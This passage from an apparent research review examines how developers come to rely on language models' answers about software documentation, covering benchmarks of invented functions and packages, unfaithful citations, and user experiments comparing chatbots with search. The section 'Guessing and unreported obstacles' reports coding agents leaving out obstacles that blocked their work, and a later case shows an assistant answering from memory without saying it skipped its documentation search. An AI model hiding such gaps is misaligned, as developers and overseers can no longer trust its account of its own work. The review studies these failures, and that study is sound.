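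The method is awkward for questions about documentation. People usually look up a default because they don't know it, so many would have no first answer to give. Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases in which the person and the AI are both wrong at the start, to isolate the effect of the advice. But a developer who deploys a server with the wrong timeout has a problem whether or not the model changed their mind, and a quick look at the documentation would have prevented it. The plain overreliance rate better measures that failure to check. Having to commit to an answer first may also make people think harder than they would at work.

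### Poor judgement or readiness to accept

People who accept many wrong answers may be unable to tell them from right ones, or they may be accepting nearly everything. Signal detection theory, a statistical method for studying how people tell signal from noise, separates the two causes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses it to analyse how people detect faulty AI outputs, and *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies it to accepting advice.

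The calculation starts with the share of right answers that people accept, H, and the share of wrong answers that they accept, F, which is the overreliance rate. The function z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A share of 50% becomes 0, 75% becomes 0.67 and 95% becomes 1.64. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The first number, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. It is 0 for someone who accepts both equally often. The second, c, is negative for people who lean towards accepting answers and positive for people who lean towards rejecting them.

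| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model users | 95% | 75% | 0.97 | −1.16 |
| Search users | 90% | 40% | 1.53 | −0.51 |

The model users are worse at telling right answers from wrong ones and also more willing to accept answers. The formulas give a rough estimate of each effect. If the search users kept their d′ of 1.53 but became as willing to accept answers as the model users, they would accept about 65% of wrong answers instead of 40%. Greater willingness to accept answers therefore explains about 25 of the 35 percentage points between the groups, and poorer judgement explains roughly the other 10.

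These measures can also help explain why people who search might catch more errors. Extra suspicion of search engines should mainly change c, while extra clues on the results page should mainly change d′. The remedy also depends on which measure changes, because a warning that only makes people more suspicious will lead them to reject more right answers along with the wrong ones.

A negative c is not a fault in itself. Berger and colleagues point out that accepting more advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person. In standard signal detection theory, the best value depends on how common errors are and what each mistake costs:

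best c = ln[(wrong answers × cost of accepting one) ÷ (right answers × cost of rejecting one)] ÷ d′

With 20 wrong answers and 80 right ones, the best c for the model users is −1.43 if accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one. Their actual c of −1.16 is slightly too cautious, even though they accept three-quarters of the wrong answers. In the earlier example, however, a check takes 3 minutes and an undetected error wastes 120. Accepting a wrong answer then wastes 117 minutes more than checking it, while rejecting a right one wastes 3. The best c is now +2.35, which means checking almost everything. Whether the model users accept answers too readily therefore depends on how much time an error wastes, which d′, c and the overreliance rate don't measure.

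Real data can suggest that people accept AI advice too rarely. Berger and colleagues analysed about 41,800 human judgements from ten datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer, faked videos and fake reviews. When people's own judgement differed from the AI's, they adopted its advice 34% of the time if it was right and about 20% if it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a d′ of roughly 0.4, meaning people were poor at telling good advice from bad, and a c of roughly +0.6, meaning they were reluctant to accept either. However, most of these systems gave a classification or a probability rather than a fluent written answer.

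Berger and colleagues counted only cases of disagreement, whereas the invented example counts all answers, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Other studies use d′ for different judgements. Participants in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) judged whether a theme was present, with several kinds of AI assistance, and those in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) judged whether a teammate was an AI or a human.

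Short tests also make d′ hard to estimate. If someone accepts every wrong answer, F is 100% and z(F) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI* uses a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of wrong answers accepted and 1 to the total number of wrong answers. A developer who accepts 3 wrong answers out of 3 then gets 3.5 ÷ 4, or 87.5%. With so few wrong answers, one decision still moves the rate by 25 points, so d′ for a single person is very imprecise.

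### Follow-up questions, pages opened and time spent

Researchers can also record whether people ask the model another question, which pages they open and how long they take. Tools can log much of this during ordinary work. But researchers can't calculate overreliance from these records without knowing whether the model's answers were right, and each behavior could have several explanations.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, showed 308 people a fictional model's answers to difficult questions. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it had clickable sources. Both explanations and sources made people more confident and less inclined to ask a follow-up question. But explanations led people to accept more wrong answers, while sources led them to accept fewer. Fewer follow-up questions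 could therefore accompany either more overreliance or less.

Earlier work asked participants whether they had used another source. Yazan and colleagues considered this too noisy, so they automatically logged the pages participants opened. Such logs are more reliable than people's memories, but they can't show what someone read or understood.

Page counts are particularly misleading for comparing models with search. Someone using a search engine normally opens a page to get an answer, whereas someone with a model's answer opens a page to check it or to learn more. Suppose a search user opens one page, an old tutorial, and copies a wrong timeout from it, while a model user gets the same wrong timeout without opening any pages. The search user has a higher page count, even though neither user has checked the answer.

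Time spent on an answer has similar problems as a measure of trust. A developer who spends 40 seconds on an answer may be checking it carefully, struggling to understand it or replying to a colleague's message. In Li and Aral's experiment, people who reported more trust in AI answers spent less time on them, yet adding reference links to the answers increased both trust and time. An experiment's design can also distort the times. Yazan and colleagues kept the next-page button inactive for ten seconds, so even people who accepted an answer at once had to wait.

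### What a fair comparison needs

To test whether people trust models more than search results, researchers have to keep accuracy equal, so Li and Aral used the same text for both. One group was told that AI had written it. Another was told that AI had not, and saw the text styled as a Google featured snippet, a box that quotes a passage above the ordinary results. This isolates the effect of the label and appearance. But the search group had no list of results to compare, so the experiment left out one of the main ways search might help people notice errors. Experiments with real tools, such as the one by Spatharioti and colleagues, include the list, but the quality of the information can differ between tools.

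As a compromise, researchers could write 100 model answers and 100 results pages themselves, putting the same errors in both for the same 20 questions. For example, the model answer might give an outdated default, and the results page might rank a tutorial with that default above the current documentation. Researchers would have to decide beforehand what makes a results page "wrong", and since people can reasonably disagree, it would be sensible to report the results under more than one definition.

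Researchers also have to know which answers are wrong, and a correct answer can become wrong over time. Yazan and colleagues asked which country has the most forest per person. The answer was Suriname during the experiment, but by 29 November it had become Guyana. Software defaults also change, so researchers should name a version in each question and test the answer on that version. The errors they seed should also resemble the mistakes the tools make. Researchers would learn little about whether developers catch outdated defaults from a test full of invented functions, because developers find the two kinds of error in different ways.

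Researchers need about 100 decisions on wrong answers to measure an overreliance rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points. That takes 5,000 answers in total if 2% are wrong, but only 200 if half are wrong. Schemmer and colleagues therefore made the AI wrong half the time, as did Yazan and colleagues. However, people who notice that many mistakes may become more suspicious than they would be at work. The 20 errors in the invented example are too few on their own, because with 20 decisions per group the 95% ranges would overlap, at about 53% to 89% for the model and 22% to 61% for search.

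Participants should be free to check answers. Both groups should have the same sources, and checking should take a realistic amount of time. Jones and colleagues told people not to look anything up, which suits a study of persuasion but removes the habit of checking, which matters most here. A study can also err by making checking too easy, for instance by putting the correct documentation page next to each answer.

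The last requirement is that mistakes have consequences and checking takes effort. Li and Aral paid a fixed $2.40, so participants lost nothing by misjudging an answer. Schemmer and colleagues added 12 cents for each correct decision to a base payment of €5.83. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people rely on AI less blindly when a right answer is worth more to them, so low stakes probably exaggerate overreliance. Of the 22 studies they reviewed, 20 used lay people, who had no professional reason to care whether they were right.

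Ideally, a study would have professional developers work under time pressure on a realistic program in which a wrong default causes a failure that they later have to fix. But researchers generally have to obtain consent before they mislead people, and Li and Aral warned participants at the start that some information might be fictitious. Developers who have just read such a warning are likely to check more than they do on an ordinary working day.

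## How often models misstate what documentation says

Models' error rates on matters that documentation settles vary widely with the question. In tests published in 2026, the strongest models invented 1% or 2% of the function names they gave for one popular Python library, but agents writing documentation misstated how software behaved in more than a third of their submissions. Error rates also go out of date quickly. For instance, the 52% rate that Kabir and colleagues found in ChatGPT's answers to programming questions is for a 2023 model.

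In most of the tests, models write code rather than explanations. The tests are still relevant, because code that passes a parameter to a function implies that the function accepts it, and a computer can check whether it does. But researchers often pick functions that have changed or tasks that are hard for models, so the error rates are probably higher than a developer would see when asking ordinary questions.

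### Invented functions and parameters

*LibEvoBench* checks answers against a table of the functions and parameters that existed in 29 releases of the Python libraries PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. A function counts as existing in a release if it appears in both the official documentation and the installed software. A program does the checking, so no person or model has to judge the answers.

The researchers tested 13 models without search or extended reasoning. In one task, a model had to name a function from a description that omitted the name. In another, it had to list a function's parameters from the function's name and the library version. The table gives results for PyTorch functions that differed between releases. The last two columns are shares of the parameters that each model listed.

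| Model | Right function | Different real function | Invented function | Parameters from another version | Invented parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.7% | 8.0% | 38.5% | 11.7% | 26.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 8.5% | 5.0% | 6.4% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.3% | 8.0% | 6.7% | 6.3% | 6.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.8% | 9.9% | 9.7% | 6.8% | 7.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.7% | 7.6% | 28.1% | 9.5% | 14.1% |

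OpenAI's models improved greatly between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, and companies have released stronger models since these tests, so current rates are probably lower. The rate also depends on the library. GPT-5.5 invented 6.7% of its function names for PyTorch and 1.5% for NumPy.

When the two best models in the table gave a wrong function name, it was more often the name of another real function than an invented one. Using the wrong real function is harder to notice, because the program may run but do something slightly different from what the developer wanted.

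Models also made more mistakes when they had to list a function's parameters than when they used the function in code. GPT-5.5 completed calls in real PyTorch programs with only 2.5% invented parameters and 1.5% from another version. The likely reason is that a model writing code can leave out a parameter it is unsure of. A developer who asks what a function accepts wants the complete list, which is what the documentation provides and what models are worse at. (Some of the "invented" parameters may work, because certain functions accept parameters that they don't list.)

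*LibEvoBench* tested the effect of adding information to the model's input, though it didn't test retrieval. Adding the function's description, again without its name, made models 10 to 20 percentage points better at filling in a missing call. Part of that gain probably came from the description indicating what the programmer was trying to do, which isn't always clear from the surrounding code. Adding the version number produced no measurable improvement, so a developer who mentions it in a prompt may get the same answer without it.

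The official documentation was also an imperfect reference for checking models' answers. PyTorch had included `torch.Size` since its earliest releases, but the documentation left it out until version 2.4, in July 2024.

### Deprecated and wrong-version calls

A stricter test is to run the code on the version the developer named. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) contains 328 problems about changes in 26 Python libraries, each for a stated version, and checks the answers with tests that the models couldn't see. In one problem, the model had to draw a chart with version 0.13.0 of the Seaborn library. GPT-4o-mini set the smoothing with `bw`, a parameter that Seaborn had deprecated in favour of `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

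The leading models of the time passed between 48% and 51% of the problems. That is now history, and it was never a pure measure of version errors, because code can fail for other reasons. The comparison between methods is more useful:

| Method, with GPT-4.1 | Problems passed |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 48.5% |
| With retrieved documentation | 58.5% |
| With the error from one failed test, and a chance to fix the code | 63.4% |

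Retrieval found only about half of the relevant documents, so some of the remaining failures were due to search. The model improved more from seeing one test result than from the documentation. This is encouraging for coding agents, which can run the code they write, but test results help only with mistakes that make a test fail.

A call to a deprecated function usually still runs. In an earlier study cited by Ashik and colleagues in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Wang and colleagues found that 25% to 38% of models' calls across eight Python libraries used deprecated functions. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) scores each answer twice on problems where either a current or a deprecated function would work. The strict score accepts only the current function, and the lenient score accepts either.

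The specially adapted model with the best strict score solved 26.83% of the problems. Its lenient score, which also counts solutions that use deprecated functions, was 4.88 points higher. About 15% of its working solutions thus relied on a deprecated function, and a developer who only ran the code would have accepted them. Retrieval had the smallest gap of any method, 3.66 points, so it seems to reduce deprecated calls without eliminating them.

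Ashik and colleagues ran tests that help explain why. They gave models a description of a change that was newer than the models' training data. Without the full documentation, only about 75% of the examples adopted the change, and 42.55% of those ran, so roughly a third of all the examples both adopted the change and worked. When a model failed to adopt a change, it left out the new function in 42.1% of cases and used the old one in 16.4%. Among the examples that adopted the change but crashed, the causes included wrong parameters (26.6%) and invented behaviour (16%).

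Asking the models to reason first, or to check their code against the documentation afterwards, raised the share of their code that ran by about 11 percentage points. The models, including CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, were old or small, and a current model would presumably do better.

### Real features described wrongly

A model can name a real setting but get its default wrong, as with the two-minute timeout in Node.js. This appears to be more common than inventing things that don't exist, which is the focus of much of the public discussion of AI errors.

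The best evidence comes from agents that write documentation. *DoGBench* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a project's code and existing documentation, along with either a code change or a report that something was missing. The agents had to decide whether the documentation needed an update and write one if so.

In an audit of 1,267 submissions, 6.1% contained fabrications, such as an invented class or command-line flag. Many more (36.6%) misstated something real, such as a default, when a feature applies, or which versions it works with.

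These rates are per submission, and a submission can contain many statements, so the chance that an answer to one question is wrong should be lower. Some labels are also uncertain. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that overstating what a feature does could reasonably count as inventing something, but relabelling some borderline cases wouldn't reverse a sixfold difference. Two of the researchers work for a company that sells documentation agents.

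The agents mostly had the information they needed. In 33.1% of submissions, an agent stopped before reading the code or specification that would have settled a question, and filled the gap with a plausible assumption. In 26.3%, it read relevant evidence but generalized too broadly from it. The agents had no internet access, but they tried to fetch necessary outside evidence that was missing in only 1.5% of 683 reviewed attempts at items that no agent handled acceptably.

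Without documentation, a model may do no better than guessing on questions about unfamiliar software. In *Evaluating Repository-level Software Documentation via Question Answering and Feature-Driven Development* (2026), models that answered questions about software projects without consulting documentation had a balanced accuracy of 48.68%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Having the right text in the input helps, but models can still copy it wrongly. *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation* (2026) describes an assistant that sometimes reworded the name of a field or got a flag, file path, version or value slightly wrong, even though it had the correct passage. Such errors matter more in documentation than in most subjects, because a paraphrased command-line flag doesn't work.

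Ghaleb (2026), in *Doc2CI*, found that models also make errors when they write configuration files from documentation. These files tell services such as GitHub Actions how to build and test a program whenever someone changes it. Ghaleb took 3,363 examples from the official documentation of four services, gave 16 models the explanatory text for each, and asked them to write the configuration. Of the 53,808 results, 97% were readable as files of the right type, but only 71% followed the service's schema, a machine-readable list of what the file may contain.

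Some of the other 29% may be incomplete rather than wrong, because the prompt asked for minimal files. The models, 14 open ones of modest size plus GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were also fairly weak. But the gap between 97% and 71% shows that a file can look right to a developer, and even pass a basic syntax check, when the service would reject it. When Ghaleb used the schema to repair the files automatically, the share that followed it rose to 94%.

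### Invented packages

Checking whether a package exists is much easier. Developers install most Python packages from the public registry PyPI, and most JavaScript packages from another, npm. If a model recommends a package that nobody has published, the installation fails. But an attacker may notice the invented name, publish malicious software under it and wait for developers to install it, a practice known as slopsquatting.

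For *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models the same prompts, about 40,000 programming questions and tasks, in April 2026 and collected 199,840 replies. In November, Churilov checked the names the models suggested against the live registries in two rounds, using two methods. A name counted as invented if none of the checks found it, or if someone registered it only after the model suggested it.

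| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Replies with an invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate in one column and the lowest in the other because it declined or wrote no usable code for nearly a third of the prompts.

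In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues used the same prompts and found average rates of 5.2% of mentions for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. *PackMonitor* (2026) gives their overall rate as 19.7% across 16 models. In Churilov's test, the open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was no worse than the commercial ones, but the best result was about the same as the best in 2024. Commercial models have therefore improved much less here than at recalling PyTorch functions, although Churilov didn't test the most expensive models from every company.

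Models invented about 2% to 3% of the packages they mentioned when answering questions programmers had posted on Stack Overflow, but about 5% when answering questions written by a language model. The first range is probably the better guide to what developers see.

Churilov also corrected earlier versions of the study, which had overstated every model's fabrication rate. The main cause was that a Python package can have one name for installation and another in code. A developer installs `scikit-learn`, for example, but writes `import sklearn`, so the earlier method counted some correct code as fabrication. Correcting this and several smaller problems lowered the rates by about a fifth, which is a reason to be careful with audits that rely on a fixed list of right answers.

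Attackers seem to exploit invented package names only rarely. Of 2,282 names the models invented, people registered 25 within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Some registrations may have come from researchers or defenders. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it, which is perhaps a larger problem.

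Churilov didn't test retrieval, but notes that it could eliminate these errors in agents. Looking up an invented name in the registry would expose it if nobody had registered it, but not if an attacker had, because the lookup would then find a real package.

### Citations that do not support the answer

A model with web search can link to the page behind its answer, and a developer might reasonably take the link as evidence that the answer agrees with the page. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether answers agree with the pages they cite, using 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities on subjects from medicine to programming. They collected answers from ten models with web search, downloaded the cited pages where they could, and had GPT-4o-mini score how faithfully each sentence reflected its source.

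Of 761,495 citations, 30.6% failed. The failure rate ranged from 12.3% for a Claude Haiku model to 44.9% for the worst model. In most of the failures, the cited page didn't support the claim at all. Although GPT-5 took 41.8% of its citations from official institutions, 42.3% of its citations failed.

The researchers compared the automatic judge with human judges on samples of 200 items and found good agreement. However, they could download only 58.3% of the pages, and a downloaded copy may differ from the text the model received. Some apparent fabrications may therefore accurately reflect a different version of the page.

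*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) reports far lower error rates in a different test and suggests that some errors occur because models answer from the short snippets in search results without opening any of the pages. When all the models received the same search results, they did this in 2.6% to 76.0% of cases, depending on the model.

| How the model used the results | Out-of-date answers | Unfaithful citations |
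|---|---|---|
| Answered from snippets alone | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Opened a page and cited it | 1.3% | 2.3% |

The models chose when to open a page, so the questions they answered from snippets may have differed in other ways from those they answered after opening one. Some questions were also about sports, where facts change much faster than software defaults. Still, snippets could plausibly cause version errors. A snippet might show that `server.timeout` defaults to two minutes but omit the line that says which version the page describes.

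The two studies differ in their questions, models and definitions of failure, so neither 30.6% nor 2.3% is a general rate for documentation. On one set of questions, 27 of the 33 relevant citations for out-of-date answers were unfaithful, compared with 6 of 694 for current answers, so a developer who opened the link for an out-of-date answer would usually have found that the page didn't support it.

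In the same study, giving models search results also raised their overall accuracy at checking claims by 27 to 42 points. Retrieving text other than documentation can also help. Lei, Noei and colleagues (2025), in *Never Come Up Empty*, found that small open models wrote better replies when given accepted answers retrieved from Stack Overflow. But the judge, GPT-4o, combined helpfulness, correctness and detail into a single score, so the improvement can't be converted into an error rate.

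### Guessing and unreported obstacles

Current models differ widely in how often they guess when they don't know an answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. The firm reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

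It would be easy to read the 59% as meaning that most of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers are wrong. But the denominator leaves out every question the model got right:

guess rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions the model declined)

Suppose two models each know the answers to 90 out of 100 questions about software. The first has a guess rate of 59%, so it answers about 6 of the other 10 questions wrongly and declines to answer about 4. The second has a guess rate of 4%, so it gives fewer than one wrong answer on average. About 6% of the answers a developer receives from the first model are wrong, compared with 0.4% from the second. In the earlier example, a three-minute check was worthwhile above an error rate of 2.5%, so the developer should check the first model's answers but not the second's, even though both models know the answers to the same number of questions.

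The guess rates in that example come from a test of general knowledge, not software manuals, so the same model may guess more or less often about a detail such as a default timeout. The results also depend on the model's effort setting. Artificial Analysis ran GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 at their maximum settings and Gemini 4 Carbon at a high one.

Coding agents can also mislead by leaving out what went wrong. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that its new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

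The behaviour OpenAI found could also matter for documentation, though the finding isn't specific to it. For example, a developer might ask an agent to follow the official guide for version 18. If the agent can't open the page and works from memory without mentioning the problem, the developer has good reason to believe the result came from the guide, and would have no reason to check it even if they check every answer that seems uncertain.

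### Three cases

The following cases come from tests and one working system. They can show how a model's answer takes the place of documentation, but not how often people are misled, because none of them records what a developer did with the answer.

Helm is a tool for installing software on clusters of computers. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that Helm 4 uses a method called Server-Side Apply by default when someone installs or upgrades software. That is true of new installations, but software first installed with Helm 3 keeps the older method after an upgrade unless the user switches. The agent explained this further down, but a reader who wanted only the default would probably have stopped at the first sentence. An answer like this can mislead even though it contains the right information, and a count of invented features would not include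 it.

Ember, a framework for building web applications, has modules with names such as `@ember/service`. These look like npm package names, but Ember supplies the modules only inside its main package. All five models that Churilov tested suggested installing modules like this separately. Ember owns that group of names, so no attacker could register one, and the installation would simply fail. The agreement between models is more worrying, because a developer who checks one model's suggestion by asking another may get the same wrong answer. Churilov found 104 package names that all five models had invented.

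*Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) examined an assistant that a company had deployed to answer questions from its documentation. Before each answer, a program selected which part of the documentation to search. For a small number of questions it selected none, and the model answered from memory. Some of these questions were general, such as how to test an access token. Others were about the company's own software, including one about the type of content that a product's API requires.

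The paper's examples show the assistant failing to search the documentation, not giving wrong answers, and the model may have known some of the facts from public sources. But users of a documentation assistant presumably expect its answers to come from the documentation. If the assistant doesn't indicate when it has skipped the search, they can't tell which answers to check.

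## Experiments comparing language models with search engines

The way people receive an answer could affect whether they notice errors like these. Researchers have compared people who use a language model with people who use a search engine, mostly on shopping, general knowledge and current affairs. Differences in stated trust were small or inconsistent. But when a model was wrong, people often accepted its answer without looking further. Only one of the experiments gave both groups equally accurate information, and it measured how people rated the answers, not whether they acted on them.

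### Choosing a delivery vehicle

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports a spring 2023 experiment in which 90 people imagined running a delivery service and chose between pairs of SUVs. The better SUV had more cargo space relative to its length, so every choice had a right answer. The researchers randomly gave each person either a search engine built on Microsoft's Bing or a tool that passed questions to GPT-3.5. The tool answered from the model's training, without sources, and treated each question as a new conversation.

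The first four choices were between popular vehicles that GPT-3.5 usually described correctly. The fifth, which was the same for everyone, included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. GPT-3.5 tended to give that vehicle's cargo space with the seats up, although the instructions asked for it with the seats folded down. A model makes a similar mistake when it gives a default value from the wrong version of a program, because in both cases the number is real but applies to different conditions.

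| | Model | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 1.6 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| Average queries per choice | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Right choices, first four | 95.3% | 92.3% |
| Right choices, fifth | 47% | 93% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 4.41 | 3.10 |

The difference on the first four choices was not statistically significant. On the fifth, it was large enough to be clear even in such a small sample, with 95% ranges of 34% to 61% for the model and 76% to 98% for search.

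Spatharioti and colleagues also traced what each of the 51 model users saw before the fifth choice. All 24 who got a right answer from the model chose the right vehicle, and all 27 who got a wrong answer chose the wrong one, an overreliance rate of 100%. They noted in their 2023 account that nobody asked again after getting a wrong measurement, although it was abnormally small.

Whether people got a right answer depended on how they asked. Of the 30 people who sent only one query, 23 got a wrong answer, and most of those had pasted in the question from the instructions. The 7 who got a right answer tended to reword it. The 11 people who sent four or more queries all got right answers, probably because they asked for one measurement at a time. A developer who asks whether Node.js will cut off a four-minute request is also asking for several facts and a conclusion at once.

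The 100% rate comes from a single question, and the conditions encouraged people to accept the answer. They were supposed to use only the tool they were given, so they could check its answer only by asking it again. The tool had usually been right on the first four choices, and the researchers paid everyone $4 however well they did. Spatharioti and colleagues also can't rule out that some people thought their job was to repeat the tool's answer.

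The gap between 47% and 93% doesn't measure how much more people trust models than search engines. The researchers picked the fifth question because GPT-3.5 tended to get it wrong, and they didn't put a matching error in the search results. Search users often landed on pages that compared the two vehicles. They may have rejected the wrong figure or never seen it, so nobody can calculate an overreliance rate for them.

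The model could still have been the better tool for some purposes. Suppose that one question in five is like the fifth choice and that the tools do equally well on the rest. Over 100 questions, model users would save about 180 minutes and make about 9 more mistakes. They would still save time overall if a mistake wasted less than about 20 minutes.

Both groups rated the reliability of their results highly, mostly 4 or 5 out of 5, with no significant difference between them. Spatharioti and colleagues conclude that model users hadn't noticed the errors. They are probably right, since nobody asked a follow-up question. But the rating covered all five choices, and someone who knew the tool had been wrong on one of them might still have given it a 4.

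Newer models have long since replaced GPT-3.5, and a current one would very likely answer the 4Runner question correctly. For their 2026 experiment, Yazan and colleagues planned to reuse questions that models with web search had recently failed, but newer models could answer most of them. The 47% is therefore a poor guide to how often people would make mistakes today. How people respond to a wrong answer is less likely to have changed, unless something prompts them to check it. Coloured highlighting on doubtful numbers did this in a second experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues.

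### The same answer under two labels

Li and Aral kept accuracy equal between AI and search by showing everyone the same text. Of their 4,927 participants, 814 read plain answers attributed to AI, and 842 read the same answers formatted as ordinary search results. The other participants saw AI answers with extra features such as links or highlighting, so the comparison between AI and search uses only about a third of the sample.

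On average, the AI label lowered trust by 0.043 points on a seven-point scale, the same as if one person in 23 had given a rating one point lower.

This difference was statistically significant in the main analysis but not in one robustness test, in which Li and Aral randomly reshuffled people between the groups 500 times and recalculated the difference each time. About 27% of the shuffles produced a difference at least as large as the observed one, so the observed difference could easily be due to chance. A likely reason for the conflict is that the main analysis treated each person's nine ratings as nine separate pieces of evidence, which made the estimate look more precise than it was.

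Participants were also less willing to share the AI version with a friend, by 0.141 points. Only 2.4% of the shuffles produced a difference at least as large. This is reasonable evidence that the label made people slightly more reluctant to share an answer, but the evidence that it made them trust the answer less is weak.

Li and Aral left mistakes by Google's AI in two of the nine answers. The answer about government policy to fight inflation included measures against deflation, such as increasing government spending. The answer about vaccines gave far too narrow an age range for a booster. The AI label significantly lowered both trust in the inflation answer and willingness to share it, and it lowered willingness to share the vaccine answer. The label may make people more alert to errors, but the pattern may also be a coincidence, because the label also lowered willingness to share the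 answer on climate change, for which the researchers report no such mistake.

People also spent about 2.5 seconds longer on each answer when it had the AI label, which would fit slightly greater caution.

Developers' trust could differ from the average, because people who had worked in technology trusted the AI answers more than other participants did, as did people who often used generative AI. In Yazan and colleagues' 2025 survey of information search, the 113 people who used both ChatGPT and Google daily gave ChatGPT 4.30 out of 5 for trustworthiness and Google 4.17. The 60 who used only Google daily gave ChatGPT 3.47 and Google 4.00. Using AI may raise people's trust in it, but people who trust it also have more reason to use it.

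### Chatbots against commercial search engines

Other teams gave people working chatbots and search engines, so the answers differed, not just the label and layout. In 2023, Xu and colleagues compared ChatGPT with Google in a small sample. According to The Decoder's *Study compares ChatGPT's and Google's search performance and user experience*, on a task that involved fact-checking a news story, the ChatGPT group scored 5.83 and the Google group scored 8.37. Xu and colleagues judged that 70.8% of the ChatGPT group relied on ChatGPT too much. As in the SUV experiment, the wording of the question affected whether the model answered correctly.

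Yazan and colleagues' review reports that Xu's ChatGPT users also expressed more trust than the Google users, even though ChatGPT's answers were inconsistent. Li and Aral found a slight difference in the other direction. Xu's participants had used a tool themselves and may have been rating how pleasant and helpful it was, whereas Li and Aral's participants could judge only the text and its label.

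Yazan and colleagues describe two experiments from 2025 in which people were no less accurate with a chatbot than with a search engine. Liang and colleagues had people use both Bing Chat and Bing's ordinary search across 24 tasks. People did equally well with both, but with the chat they felt more successful, spent less time and clicked less. Kaiser and colleagues asked people to pick the best of several options using either ChatGPT or Google, and let them visit other websites. ChatGPT users visited fewer sites and did no worse. NIM's *How Generative AI Is Transforming Consumer Decision Making* describes what appears to be the same experiment, in which 1,503 Americans chose a smartphone or a theme park from three alternatives.

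These results qualify the SUV experiment's findings, because visiting fewer sites did no measurable harm. But equal average accuracy can hide worse results in some cases. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Si and others in which people checked claims using either ChatGPT or Wikipedia passages. The ChatGPT users were faster and about as accurate overall, but they did worse when its explanation was wrong.

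Mayerhofer and colleagues (2025), as summarized by Yazan and colleagues, found that people who mainly used a chatbot were more confident than others even when their accuracy was low. Several considered the chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable". If people chose how much to use the chatbot, some of the difference in confidence may come from the kind of person who prefers one.

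### When people are free to check

In their 2026 experiment, Yazan and colleagues gave participants a chatbot with a button beside it that opened Google. The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1, could search the web and linked to its sources. Each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones.

One question was which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, from a 2001 study, but the chatbot answered Asian elephants, from a better-known 2006 study. An outdated default can be similarly hard to catch when it is better known than the current one.

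Participants had access to Google, but their odds of choosing the right answer were still nearly eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong.

#### Who checked

The all-or-nothing checking in the logs is not how people saw themselves. When Yazan and colleagues asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 people described checking some answers but not others. The logs show only 54 people who opened ordinary websites for some questions and not for the rest. (Some of the others may have checked selectively in another way, for example by asking a different chatbot.)

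People who generally trusted chatbots, and so checked less elsewhere, were more likely to send the experiment's chatbot another message. Asking the same chatbot again is a weak check, because a model that has misread its sources once may do so again. People were more likely to open ordinary websites when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot, but no more likely when its answer was wrong.

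Hardly anyone followed the chatbot's links, which led to about 1% of the ordinary websites people visited. Developers who behave the same way would gain little from a model that links to the right documentation page.

The experiment may underestimate overreliance. Yazan and colleagues excluded people who agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes. This is a sensible filter for careless participants, but it could also remove the most trusting ones. The researchers say most people who started the survey quit after the introduction because of the browser extension that recorded their visits. Knowing about the recording may have made those who stayed more diligent.

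#### A warm style

The experiment also varied the chatbot's tone. A warm version gave the same answers as the neutral one, but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended by offering to explore the topic further. Participants rated the warm version's warmth at 5.66 out of 7, compared with 4.78 for the neutral version.

The warm style roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with the chatbot when it was wrong. Someone with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance with the warm one. Yet only 7 people mentioned the chatbot's manner when they explained their decisions, and 4 of them counted it against the chatbot.

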